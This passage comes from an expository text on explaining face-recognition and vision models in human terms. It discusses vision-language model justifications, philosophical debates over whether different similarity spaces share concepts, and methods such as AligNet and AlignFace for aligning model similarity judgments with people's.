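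If an operator uses a conventional recogniser and asks a vision-language model to explain its matches, the explanation comes entirely from the second system. Giving that model the recogniser's score and decision doesn't solve this. Estrada-Real and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given this information compared faces more accurately but still mentioned features that nobody could verify or that weren't there.

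Vision-language models may eventually replace conventional recognisers for some purposes, which would remove the second system. The best of the four, Gemma, had an error rate of 1.3% at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, compared with 5.6% for the best conventional recogniser. This comparison probably overstates Gemma's advantage. The conventional recognisers missed about 6% of matches even at fairly lenient thresholds, whereas those in the SCOUT study missed at most 0.33% on photographs from the same collection. The choice of pairs or the preparation of the images may have raised the conventional recognisers' error rate here. At a strict threshold, with one false match in 10,000 pairs of strangers, Gemma missed 21% of matches, while the conventional recognisers still missed about 6%.

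Estrada-Real and colleagues judged the justifications by reading them, because they had no correct explanations for comparison. They selected difficult cases and checked whether each text referred to visible features, compared the two faces and expressed a suitable degree of doubt. In one case, Gemma gave two different people a similarity of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. Estrada-Real and colleagues considered this text specific and well grounded in the photographs, even though the verdict was wrong.

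The text may well describe the two faces fairly, but inspecting it can't reveal whether the features it mentions affected the score. Two faces can have similar noses, for example, without the noses having affected the score. The researchers could have checked by altering the noses and computing a new score. Their inspection is an informal test of match in a handful of cases, and it doesn't test use or transfer. A convincing description of a false match may also do harm. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act identifies over-reliance on a system's output as a risk that human oversight must address.

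In another of their experiments, a third model received the scores from two others, with or without the justifications, and produced a final score. The best combination had an error rate of 1.17% without the justifications and 1.22% with them. For this model, at least, the justifications contained almost no useful information about identity beyond the scores. They did seem to matter when the two scores were far apart, such as 0.95 and 0.00. In those cases the third model usually favored the lower score, which wasn't always correct.

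The texts were most useful for photographs that showed several people. In one case, two models gave a low score to a genuine match, and their justifications suggested that they had compared the wrong faces. Gemma, which had both the photographs and the texts, detected this and focused on the right person. A human examiner could also use a justification to spot a possible mix-up, then check by cropping each photograph to the intended face and running the comparison again.

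## Whether different similarity spaces can share a concept

The explanations of face matches described so far failed for particular reasons, such as a language model's mistakes or an arbitrary order of covering. A philosophical objection implies that no method could succeed. According to this objection, "wide nose" expresses a concept that belongs to people's way of ordering faces, and a network that orders faces differently lacks that concept, so the words can't truthfully describe what the network does. The argument combines ideas from philosophers who disagreed with one another and wrote before modern face recognition existed.

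### Recognising a face without being able to say how

The philosopher Michael Polanyi began his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell", according to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003). His first example was recognizing a face. We can pick out someone we know among a thousand people, or even a million, but we usually can't say how.

Polanyi then considered an apparent exception: the police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which they could put together a reasonable likeness. With pictures instead of words, witnesses can therefore convey much of what they know. Polanyi replied that they still have to match a remembered nose with one in the collection, and can't say how they do that either.

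This observation is about how people recognise something, not whether they share a concept of it. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, discusses people who sort day-old chicks by sex. After four to six weeks of training, a beginner might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy, and experienced sorters reach 98% at more than 1,000 an hour. Some accounts suggest that the sorters can't explain how they do it, although Thornton thinks this exaggerates the mystery. Either way, "male" and "female" are shared concepts, because anyone can check a sorter's answer by letting the chick grow up. Two friends can likewise correct each other about whether a photograph shows Anna, even if neither could describe her face. Polanyi's example is therefore a reason to distrust lists of facial features as explanations of how people or machines recognise faces, but not a reason to think that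 concepts of faces are private.

Thornton also questions Polanyi's assumption that recognition always depends on details the person is unaware of. Someone who recognises his own raincoat may be attending to the right details. He can point to how the sleeve and shoulder look, though he couldn't describe them with the coat out of sight. On Thornton's account, people convey tacit knowledge by demonstrating it in a particular situation, to an audience that can see what they mean. The police collection and the prototype explanations discussed earlier both work this way. But a demonstration fails if the audience sees a different likeness from the one intended, which is the difficulty between people and networks.

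### A face network without named features

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that brains store knowledge as patterns of activity across many neurons, and very little of it as sentences. In his 1995 book *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*, he illustrated this with the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell's work on face recognition. *EMPATH* describes a network of this kind that Cottrell built with Janet Metcalfe around 1990.

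Ten women and ten men, all psychology students, were each photographed feigning eight emotions, which gave 160 photographs. Cottrell and Metcalfe aligned the eyes and mouths, reduced each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and evened out the brightness. The first part of the network had 4,096 inputs, one for each pixel, then 40 hidden units, then 4,096 outputs. It learned to reproduce each photograph at the outputs, without using names or other labels. Because all the information had to pass through the hidden units, the network had to summarise each face in 40 numbers. Other small networks then learned to predict the person's identity, sex and feigned emotion from those numbers.

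The network identified the person in 99% of the photographs, mistaking one woman for another in one picture, and got the sex right every time. It was less accurate on emotions, particularly negative ones, which the students had also expressed less clearly. The network had trained on the photographs used to test identity and sex. Those results therefore show that 40 numbers were enough to distinguish these 160 pictures, but not whether the network would have recognised the same students in photographs taken on another day.

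Each hidden unit depended on the whole picture, and none corresponded to a nose or a mouth. When Cottrell and Metcalfe displayed what the units responded to, the results looked like random noise. They then calculated the main directions in which the 40 numbers varied from photograph to photograph, and turned 16 of these directions back into pictures, which resembled blurred faces. They called them *holons*, because each covered the whole face, and contrasted them with the distances between facial features that an earlier recognition system had measured.

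The network thus separated faces using patterns that nobody has named. This is weaker evidence against shared concepts than it first appears, because the researchers calculated the holons after training, and the holons describe the same 40 numbers as the noisy units, in different coordinates. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet and showed that a change of coordinates can leave single units without names while the concepts can still be read from the layer. The same was true of Cottrell and Metcalfe's network, where a single layer of weights could distinguish "male" from "female" using units that had no names.

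That success is also limited evidence, because only 20 people took part. As with a small probe set, a flat boundary could probably have divided them in almost any way, such as by whether they were born on a Monday. Testing whether the boundary reflects a general pattern for sex would require photographs of new people.

### The objection in steps

Churchland took a concept to be a position or region in a space like this one. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss a diagram from his 1995 book of a three-dimensional face space, in which one dimension can stand for nose width. Churchland called three dimensions unrealistic and guessed that people use at least twenty. The ArcFace embeddings described earlier have 512. Churchland (1998), in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, also used neural-network models in an account of moral knowledge.

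This view has trouble meeting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's condition that concepts be public, meaning that many people can have the same one. In his 1998 book *Concepts*, he argued that general statements about people's minds would otherwise be lost. For example, "Thirsty people look for water" couldn't apply to everyone if each person had a slightly different concept of water. *Review of Concepts* (Stainton and Viger, 2000) describes the book's case against identifying concepts by their place in a web of beliefs. It also describes the "atomist alternative" that Fodor preferred, on which a concept's identity doesn't depend on its connections with other concepts.

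The following argument against concept-based explanation is assembled here from these claims and from the measurements in earlier sections.

1. Fodor holds that different people must be able to have the same concept, and that having similar ones is not enough.
2. Churchland holds that a concept is a position or region in a similarity space.
3. Fodor and Lepore hold that such a position means nothing apart from the dimensions of its own space, and that minds can differ in their dimensions and in how much weight they give to each.
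4. If all three claims are true, minds with different spaces don't share concepts. Fodor and Lepore use this consequence as a reason to reject the second claim.
5. Muttenthaler and colleagues, among others, found that vision models order images differently from people.
6. Vision models therefore don't share people's concepts.
7. A word truthfully describes what a system does only if the system has the concept that the word expresses. None of the philosophers above asserts this, but the argument doesn't work without it.
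8. A common word such as "wide nose" therefore misdescribes the network.

No one in the original dispute accepted the whole argument. Fodor and Lepore defended the first and third claims to refute the second, while Churchland defended the second and relaxed the first. In the odd-one-out experiments, people disagreed often enough that no predictor could score much above 67%. If the first four steps were right, any difference between similarity spaces would prevent two minds from sharing a concept, so two people who disagreed about the knife, the table and the candelabra could not both have the concept of a table. It is more reasonable to conclude that one of the premises is false.

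Fodor and Lepore's third claim still matters because it identifies a real gap in Churchland's account. They first made their objections in their 1992 book *Holism*, and the 1999 paper illustrates them with two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. The other has never heard of Guadalajara, so that person's space has no dimension for how far things are from it. We can't use the geometry to tell whether the two concepts are similar, because distance is defined only between points in the same space.

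People can also have the same dimensions but weight them differently. In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, two people agree that being well read is relevant when judging philosophers and engineers, but one thinks it matters for philosophers and the other for engineers. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to say how different this makes the two people's concepts. The second example is closer to vision models, where reweighting the embeddings with a matrix removes much, but not all, of the disagreement with people.

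Their other main question is what makes a dimension stand for the width of a nose. If it stood for the weight of the face's owner instead, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. It is also unclear which things should serve as dimensions for which others. We can place an apple in a space of colours, but we could equally place red in a space of fruits, near the apple. Churchland's diagram names its dimensions, but Cottrell's 40 hidden units had no names, so a researcher who wants to talk about noses has to establish what a direction in the space stands for, as with a modern embedding.

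### Whether similar concepts are enough

Churchland answered that two minds don't need identical concepts, only similar ones. Fodor and Lepore replied that similarity can't serve the purposes for which we need the idea of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of a comatose Nixon. An imitation diamond is made to be as similar to a diamond as possible, but someone who wants a diamond won't settle for the imitation. They argue that similar things, unlike identical ones, are alike only in some respects, and it can matter a great deal which respects those are.

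Similarity doesn't make a statement even roughly true. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't roughly true that dogs are cats. The same applies to explanations. Suppose a pattern in a classifier responds to chequered things and never to striped ones. The explanation "zebra, because striped" would be false, even though chequered things resemble striped things in many ways and the two may lie close together in both the human space and the model's.

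Fodor and Lepore make a related distinction in a footnote. Two categories can be similar because they cover many of the same things, or because the things they cover resemble one another. Male and female college seniors are similar groups with no members in common, while male truck drivers and male college students probably share some members but are less alike. The match condition is about the first kind of similarity, overlap. A pattern that is active in 95 of 100 striped pictures and in few others can reasonably be called "striped" for most purposes, wherever the model places stripes in relation to checks. Churchland's claim that similarity suffices is much more plausible for overlap than for closeness in a space.

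Even then, approximations can add up. In Fodor and Lepore's example, the word "cat" is close in meaning to part of a sentence about a leopard on a mat, since both involve felines. Part of that sentence is in turn close to part of one about a damaging explosion, since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the explosion sentence resembles the meaning of "cat". A concept-based explanation also has several links, from the word to a direction in the embedding space and from that direction to the output. If a is people's rating of how striped a picture is, b is the position along the direction and c is the zebra score, the correlations satisfy

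r_ac ≥ r_ab r_bc − √((1 − r_ab²)(1 − r_bc²)).

If both correlations are 0.8, the correlation between the ratings and the zebra score could be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If both are 0.7, it could be slightly negative. Two fairly good approximations therefore don't guarantee a good explanation, so researchers have to test the connection between the word and the output directly.

Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to be unmoved by all this. They guessed that he would give up the traditional tasks of a theory of meaning, such as stating exactly when a sentence is true, and they refused to follow him without knowing what the new theory would achieve instead. Concept-based explanation has the more modest task of finding words that let a reader predict what a model will do. Sameness of concept would guarantee this, but predictions can be right to a degree, so a large overlap in the relevant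 cases can be enough.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

Churchland also had to show that similarity makes sense between spaces with different dimensions. In 1998 he pointed to work by Cottrell and Aarre Laakso, which they published in 2000. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task, but varied how they encoded the inputs and how many hidden units the networks had. They then compared the distances between hidden states. If a_i and b_i are the states that input i produces in two networks, the distances for a pair of inputs are

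|a_i − a_j| and |b_i − b_j|.

Each distance is a single number, however many units the network has, so researchers can compare two networks' lists of distances directly. Representational similarity analysis is based on this idea. Laakso and Cottrell found that the networks they compared had reached similar arrangements despite their differences, and presented this as a rebuttal of Fodor and Lepore.

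In their 1999 paper, Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a *semantic* space, each dimension stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, while in a *neural* space each dimension is the activity of one neuron. A method for comparing neural spaces shows how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but Fodor and Lepore's question was how minds with different beliefs can have similar concepts. They argued that inferring similar concepts from similar brain states requires an argument, and that Churchland hadn't given one.

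Fodor and Lepore also tried to show by example that the inference fails. Suppose one person's space has only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Another person's space adds a dimension for how animate things are, and this person believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Both people put rocks in the same place on the three shared dimensions, so the first space fits perfectly inside the second. But Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

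The example works against the claim, which Fodor and Lepore attribute to Churchland, that fitting one space inside another preserves concepts. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Suppose the common coordinates are (8, 4, 6) for a rock, (8, 4, 4) for a brick and (8, 7, 6) for a turtle, and the second person rates the animacy of the three, in that order, at 9, 0 and 5.

| Pair | Distance for the first person | Distance for the second person |
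|---|---|---|
| rock, brick | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| rock, turtle | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| brick, turtle | 3.6 | 6.2 |

The rock's nearest neighbour is the brick for the first person and the turtle for the second. The correlation between the two lists is about −0.8, so the measure detects the disagreement that Fodor and Lepore had in mind. Churchland, as they quote him, required the two spaces to contain solids of the same shape, and these two triangles have different shapes.

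A stronger form of their objection is that comparing two spaces requires a standard that neither space provides. Suppose two networks have each placed ten categories at equal distances from one another, a limit that long training can approach. The distances would then match equally well under any of the 3,628,800 ways to pair the categories, including those that pair the first network's zebras with the second network's fire engines. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem because they knew which input had produced each state. Photographs serve the same purpose in comparisons between people and vision models. The common standard is therefore a set of things outside both spaces. Researchers have to choose that set, and a set of photographs without rocks would not reveal the disagreement about animacy.

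How to measure distance is also a choice, and the linear-map argument showed that distances can change while every answer stays the same. The reverse can also happen. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose activity causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, their activity might have a different function or none. Similarly, two classifiers could have identical embeddings, and therefore perfectly correlated distances, while only one of them gives any weight to the direction for stripes, so the explanation "zebra, because striped" would be false of the other.

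Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate theories, including Churchland's, that explain representation by structural resemblance. On such theories, the relations between a system's internal states correspond to relations between the things those states represent. This suggests comparing each face space with a different common standard, the actual differences between faces. But faces differ in bone structure, skin, age and much else, so someone would still have to decide which differences count, as Goodman's argument about similarity implies.

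People share words without measuring one another's neural distances. Thornton discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two. The pupil writes the correct series up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The examples he has seen don't rule out his continuation, and he could misunderstand any further explanation too. Some readers of Wittgenstein conclude that something else, hidden in people, must determine how they continue. Thornton follows John McDowell in rejecting this and holds that, for people who take part in the practice of adding, the instruction already determines what comes after 1,000.

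On this view, two people share "striped" because they apply it alike and accept correction by the same standards, and their similarity spaces may differ as long as they keep up this shared practice. This meets Fodor's demand for publicity without requiring identical positions in a space. The view is less helpful for networks, because training corrects a classifier's use of "zebra" against the annotators' labels, but nobody corrects the direction that a researcher later calls "striped". Like the pupil, that direction may match our use of the word on every picture in the probe set and differ on the next one.

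### Relations to the world

Comparing the networks worked only because each state had a known connection with something outside the network. Externalists about meaning think such connections largely determine what words and thoughts are about. An example from Fodor and Lepore illustrates this, though they draw no externalist conclusion from it. Homer knew that water is wet, that people can drink it and that it freezes in winter, but the rest of his beliefs about nature were very different from ours. If a concept is a position among beliefs, it is hard to say whether he had our concept of water. An externalist can answer that Homer and we have dealt with the same stuff, and that this is enough for his word and ours to refer to it.

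This reply denies the second premise of the argument. If content depends on relations to the world, a difference in internal distances need not change it. Fodor and Lepore raised a similar objection to Churchland. They understood him to accept that the dimensions of a space get their meaning from causal relations with the world, so that a dimension stands for redness because red things affect it. They asked why a representation of dogs could not likewise get its meaning from its causal relation to dogs, regardless of its position in a space.

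Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to artificial systems and argue that existing versions of it are too closely tied to human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, after which her bank rejects her mortgage application. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Inspecting the network's connections doesn't answer her question, since the same network could have learned to predict political views or favourite films from different training data. Their starting point is that the number concerns credit risk because of its causal history, which in this example includes SmartCredit's training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

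A zebra classifier has a similar history. Annotators applied the word "zebra" to photographs of zebras, and training tied one of the model's outputs to their labels. An externalist can therefore say that this output is about zebras even if the cluster nearest to zebras in the embedding space contains fire engines. This view also explains why the model is wrong when it labels a horse in a striped blanket "zebra". If the output meant whatever falls in a certain region of the model's space, that label would be correct by definition.

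The reply is less convincing for the patterns that concept-based explanations usually name. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit, which has produced the number 13,483, and asks what that means. The bank insists that it means nothing by itself. No assessor ever labelled that neuron, and no annotator labelled the direction for stripes. An externalist could say that the direction represents stripes because striped things activate it. But if railings activate it too, it could either represent stripes and sometimes activate in error, or represent stripes or railings and always activate correctly. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between these interpretations the disjunction problem. It arises for real networks. In one, Mahner and colleagues found a dimension that seemed to represent animals but also had high values for cages and mesh.

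Even if a pattern is about whatever made it useful during training, this does little to determine what a pattern in a face recognition model is about. The labels record only who is in each photograph. If wide noses tend to cast wide shadows, a pattern that responds to either could help to tell people apart, and the labels give no basis for treating one as the pattern's true subject and the other as a source of error.

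Externalism also does not address the transfer condition. Homer and a modern chemist may both refer to water, but they would predict different results from passing an electric current through it. Similarly, a network's output may truly be about zebras even though the network gives the same output for scraps of zebra skin on a blank background. The externalist reply defends the word "zebra" as true of the output, but whether the word helps a reader depends on which new pictures the network will classify as zebras, and the differences in similarity still affect that.

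### Explaining a thermostat by temperature

The seventh premise, which links the network's concepts to the truth of an explanation, is the easiest to reject. An explainer may use a concept that the system lacks, as with the coin-sorting machine. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms until it breaks an electrical contact. "The heating went off because the room reached 20 degrees" is a good explanation, although the thermostat has no concept of temperature.

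The explanation can be good even if the thermostat's distances between temperatures differ from ours. Suppose a badly made strip has bent by 1 millimetre at 15 degrees, 2 millimetres at 20 degrees and 6 millimetres at 25 degrees. We place 20 degrees halfway between the other two, but the strip's position at 20 degrees is four times as close to its position at 15 as to its position at 25. The strip still bends further whenever the temperature rises, so if the contact breaks at 2 millimetres, the heating goes off at 20 degrees. The explanation requires that the bend follow the temperature (the match condition) and control the heating (the use condition). A reader who knows the setting can also predict what the heating will do tomorrow.

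Likewise, "It returned a match because both noses are wide" can be true as long as the width of the noses affected the score. The seventh premise is plausible only for sentences like "It returned a match because it judged both noses to be wide", which implies that the network made a judgement.

A critic can object that the thermostat is too easy a case, because its designer chose the two metals for the way they bend with temperature. A face network was trained only to tell people apart, not to track the width of noses. It may respond to a mixture of width, shadow and camera angle that people have no word for, a problem discussed in a later section. An explanation in human concepts can mislead us even about the thermostat. If it hangs in direct sunlight, it may turn off the heating in a cold room, and someone who relies on "the room was warm enough" will make the wrong prediction on sunny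 mornings.

This reply is correct, but it no longer supports the general objection. The reply is that a particular word may not match what the network responds to, and researchers can test this. They could widen the noses in a set of photographs without changing the shadows, then change the shadows without widening the noses, and see which affects the scores. If only the width does, the explanation is true of those photographs, whatever distances the network assigns between faces in general and whether or not it has a concept of a nose.

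## Training models to judge similarity as people do

Researchers can try to train a vision model to judge similarity as people do, instead of explaining a model that judges it differently. Most of this work uses odd-one-out choices about photographs of objects, but AlignFace, a 2026 model, applies the idea to faces.

### A linear correction that preserves close neighbours

As an earlier section described, a matrix W fitted to human choices can bring a model closer to people. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, examined how such a correction affects what else the model can do. They used 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about the same 1,854 kinds of object as before. If S_ij is the similarity of images i and j after the correction, the model's probability for the pair that a person put together, a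 and b, is

p = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)),

where i, j and k are the three images in the triplet. The fitting makes the average of −log p as small as possible.

Suppose a person shown a lizard, a dog and a fern pairs the lizard with the dog. If the model's similarities are 2 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and fern, the probability p that the model chooses the same pair is 0.24. If a correction lowers lizard and fern to 1 and raises lizard and dog to 3, p rises to 0.84.

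The simplest version of the method adds only a penalty on large entries in W, which shrinks any direction that the triplets don't require. Triplets of randomly chosen objects mostly test distinctions between broad kinds, such as animals and tools, so the correction can shrink a direction that separates two breeds of dog to a tenth of its length. According to the linear-map argument, a readout could compensate with a coefficient ten times as large, but a classifier trained on a few examples, with its own penalty on large coefficients, may not find it.

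Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, which minimises

(1 − α)H + αN + λ|W − wI|².

H is the average of −log p. N compares each image's similarities to other images before and after the correction, and is high if former close neighbours have moved apart. The last term keeps W close to wI, a matrix that stretches everything equally, where I is the identity matrix and w is the average of W's diagonal entries. The constants α and λ set how much each term counts. The table shows the results for a large version of CLIP.

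| Measure | Original | Fitted to choices only | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with odd-one-out choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Images whose nearest neighbour stayed the same | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Classification accuracy after five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Score for detecting images from outside a category | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The two corrections match people's choices almost equally well, but the first reduces classification accuracy by 20 percentage points. Increasing agreement with people therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although optimizing for agreement alone can. Even with the second correction, two other CLIP models lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on the two most fine-grained sets of categories. With the same correction, networks trained on ImageNet improved on very broad categories but hardly at all on the others.

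### A teacher model that labels millions of triplets

A linear correction can only reweight and recombine what a model already represents. AligNet, a method that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, retrains the whole network. This requires far more similarity judgements than people have made, so a second model generates them.

That model, the teacher, is a version of SigLIP with a linear correction. The researchers fitted the correction to estimated probabilities for each of the three possible pairs instead of single choices, so for the knife, table and candelabra, the teacher learns how people's answers are likely to divide as well as which answer is most common. The correction raised SigLIP's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 67%.

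The researchers then sorted roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's distances. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher calculated probabilities for the pairs. Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to minimise

average of Σ p log(p/q) + λ|θ − θ₀|²,

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and θ and θ₀ are the student's weights now and before this training. The second term discourages the student from changing more than necessary.

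To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Some triplets showed broadly different things, and others showed three images from the same category. The researchers also report how much of the improvement can be achieved by applying the linear correction alone, or by training the student to copy an uncorrected teacher, without any human similarity judgements.

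| Model and triplets | Original | Linear correction | Uncorrected teacher | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 1,854 objects | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-B, broad differences | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B, same category | 46.0% | 42.7% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP, 1,854 objects | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP, broad differences | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
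| SigLIP, same category | 53.4% | 57.7% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

The full method gives the best result in every row. For ViT-B, a classifier trained on category labels, copying the uncorrected teacher accounts for over 60% of the improvement on broad differences, which means much of that gain came from imitating a better model rather than from human judgements. For SigLIP, the linear correction alone gives nearly all of the improvement on that test. SigLIP already had most of the information that people use for broad comparisons, while ViT-B seems to have needed more than a linear change.

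The models' scores for broad differences exceed the human reliability figure of 61.9%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The human figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, whereas the models' scores measure agreement with the majority answer itself, which is easier to predict than one person's choice.

The retrained models also did better on many other tasks. Classification from a single example per category improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset tested. Accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

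After retraining, the model represented lizards as less similar to plants and fruits and more similar to other animals. This change might make the model's internal patterns easier to name, since Colin and colleagues found that models that agreed with people on broad comparisons tended to have features that people could locate and describe. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their retrained models, so researchers could repeat Colin and colleagues' tests on the same network before and after retraining.

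Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that perfect agreement with people's judgements may not be desirable, because those judgements contain errors and contradictions and may differ between individuals and cultures. Their models do not account for the effects of context that Born and colleagues measured.

### AlignFace and its twenty attributes

For AlignFace, Huang and colleagues asked people about named attributes as well as overall similarity. They chose 20 attributes that earlier research had found to influence how people perceive faces. Thirteen describe a part or surface, such as nose shape or skin texture, and seven describe proportions and outlines, such as jaw width or the distance between the pupils.

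They started with photographs of 120 people, 80 of them White and 40 Asian, and edited between 3 and 15 attributes at a time. Each of the 480 triplets contains an original photograph and two edited versions. One group of 78 participants chose which version looked more like the original. Another group of 611 made the same choice while considering only one attribute, such as lip colour. After exclusions, 8,880 overall ratings and 72,450 attribute ratings remained. Each triplet had about 18 overall ratings, and seven or eight ratings for each attribute.

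AlignFace is a kind of concept bottleneck model. A vision-language model takes in two faces and the name of an attribute, and further layers turn its output into a number c_i for how much the faces differ in that attribute. The overall distance is

d = σ(β + Σ f_i(c_i)),

where each f_i is a curve learned from the data, β is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. No curve can slope downwards, so a larger difference in an attribute never makes two faces count as more alike. AlignFace calculates d for the original with A and for the original with B, and selects the version with the smaller distance.

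For example, suppose A differs from the original by 0.1 in forehead height and 0.6 in lip colour, and B differs by 0.5 and 0.1. If the forehead curve gives 0.1 for A and 1.5 for B, and the lip curve gives 0.3 for A and 0 for B, the totals are 0.4 for A and 1.5 for B. AlignFace selects A because forehead height adds 1.4 more to B's total than to A's, while lip colour adds only 0.3 more to A's. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.4 gives exactly the difference between the totals, 1.1. The weighted regions that Doh and colleagues gave to a language model do not add up exactly in this way.

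In a sum, the effect of one attribute on the total can't depend on another, so the problem with the eyes and mouth in the earlier invented match can't arise either. In case people's judgements are less simple than this, Huang and colleagues tried replacing the curves with a small network that let one attribute's effect depend on another. It agreed with people about as well as the curves did. A version with straight lines instead of curves did worse.

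They trained the attribute predictions first and held them fixed while learning the curves. This removes one source of the leakage described earlier, because training on the overall ratings can't change the attribute predictions.

### How well AlignFace agrees with people

AlignFace agreed with people's overall choices on 87.0% of the test triplets, compared with 50% for guessing. The table's scores for the other models are approximate, calculated from how far Huang and colleagues report they fell below AlignFace. FLIP is a version of CLIP trained on faces.

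| Model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| AlignFace, built on FLIP | 87% |
| AlignFace, built on CLIP | 84% |
| DreamSim, trained on human similarity judgements | 80% |
| CLIP | 79% |
| FLIP | 79% |
| ArcFace | 75% |
| CosFace | 72% |
| FaceNet | 70% |

AlignFace's lead over DreamSim, CLIP and FLIP is not statistically significant. The reported differences are consistent with a test of only 61 triplets for AlignFace and 76 for the other models, which would give AlignFace a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. Huang and colleagues also left out triplets where people's votes were close, so the figures describe the clearer cases.

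The lead over the face recognition models is larger. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because those models had less training data and no training on text. Another likely reason is that face recognition models learn to ignore changes that don't affect a person's identity, and every triplet consists of variations on one photograph. The test therefore measures how much an edit seems to change a face, which may differ from how alike two strangers look.

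Agreement on individual attributes averaged 79%. It was highest for hair length, eyebrow shape and forehead height, and lowest for nose shape, jaw width and chin shape. When Huang and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, the model's predicted differences closely followed physical measurements of the nine attributes they checked, including nose size and jaw width. The names of these attributes therefore seem to fit the model's numbers well when only one attribute changes, but less reliably when several change together.

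Some evidence also suggests that the model works for new people. Versions trained on one of the two photograph collections agreed with people on 81.3% of triplets, whether the triplets came from the same collection or the other. Agreement on attributes fell from 78.3% on the same collection to 73.2% on the other, so the overall judgement carried over better than the reasons for it.

### Different weights for own-group and other-group faces

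People are often better at recognising faces from their own ethnic group. To see whether they also judge the similarity of those faces differently, Huang and colleagues analysed choices by White and Asian participants only. They fitted one set of curves to choices about faces from the participant's own group and another to choices about faces from the other group. The table shows some of the attributes' shares of total importance.

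| Attribute | Own-group faces | Other-group faces |
|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| Height of face relative to width | 15.9% | 9.8% |
| Forehead height | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Eye size | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Eye shape | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| Nose shape | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Skin texture | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Skin colour | 1.5% | 7.0% |

The first three attributes account for 47% of the total for own-group faces but only 25% for other-group faces, for which skin, eye shape and nose shape matter more. Suppose one edited face has a different skin tone and another has longer hair. Two participants could disagree about which looks more like the original because only one participant belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph. A model that matches the average of their answers may therefore not match either participant's judgment.

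The exact percentages are uncertain because only 35 White and 35 Asian people made the overall judgements. The difference between own-group and other-group judgements may also partly reflect a difference between White and Asian participants, whatever faces they saw. Two thirds of the faces were White, so White participants would have made about two thirds of the own-group judgements, and Asian participants about two thirds of the other-group judgements. Either way, there is no single human standard for a model to match, so its developers have to decide whose judgements to use.

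### Explaining one model with another

Huang and colleagues built AlignFace so that it can be explained in human terms. Its distance depends only on the 20 attribute numbers, so it meets the use condition. It meets the match condition to the extent that the numbers follow people's judgements of each attribute. Huang and colleagues tested the model's agreement with people, but not whether people who read its explanations can predict its answers for new faces, so transfer remains untested.

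Such a model may not correctly explain the scores of a separate recogniser. Suppose ArcFace gives two photographs a similarity of 0.45, which is above the threshold, and AlignFace rates the foreheads and jaws as similar. Saying that the faces match because of the forehead and jaw would use AlignFace's comparison to explain ArcFace's score, but ArcFace might have given the same score if the foreheads had been quite different.

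The two models don't always give the same answer. If they had judged the same triplets, and ArcFace had agreed with people on 75% and AlignFace on 87%, they would have chosen different faces in 12% to 38% of cases. Where they differ, AlignFace's reasons support an answer that ArcFace didn't give. The commercial systems that Hancock and colleagues tested often matched a man's photograph with a version altered to look female. A model that judged similarity as people do might give many reasons why those faces look different, but none would explain why the commercial systems matched them.

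Closer agreement would reduce such conflicts, but it wouldn't show that the reasons were the same. Two networks can make the same choice for different reasons, as a network and people did in the study by Mahner and colleagues. To find out whether the forehead affected ArcFace's output, someone would have to alter the forehead and run ArcFace again.

A more relevant substitute would keep the 20 named attributes but learn its curves from ArcFace's scores instead of people's choices. The curves would then show how well the attributes predict those scores. This could help an auditor, although an attribute could predict the scores without affecting them.

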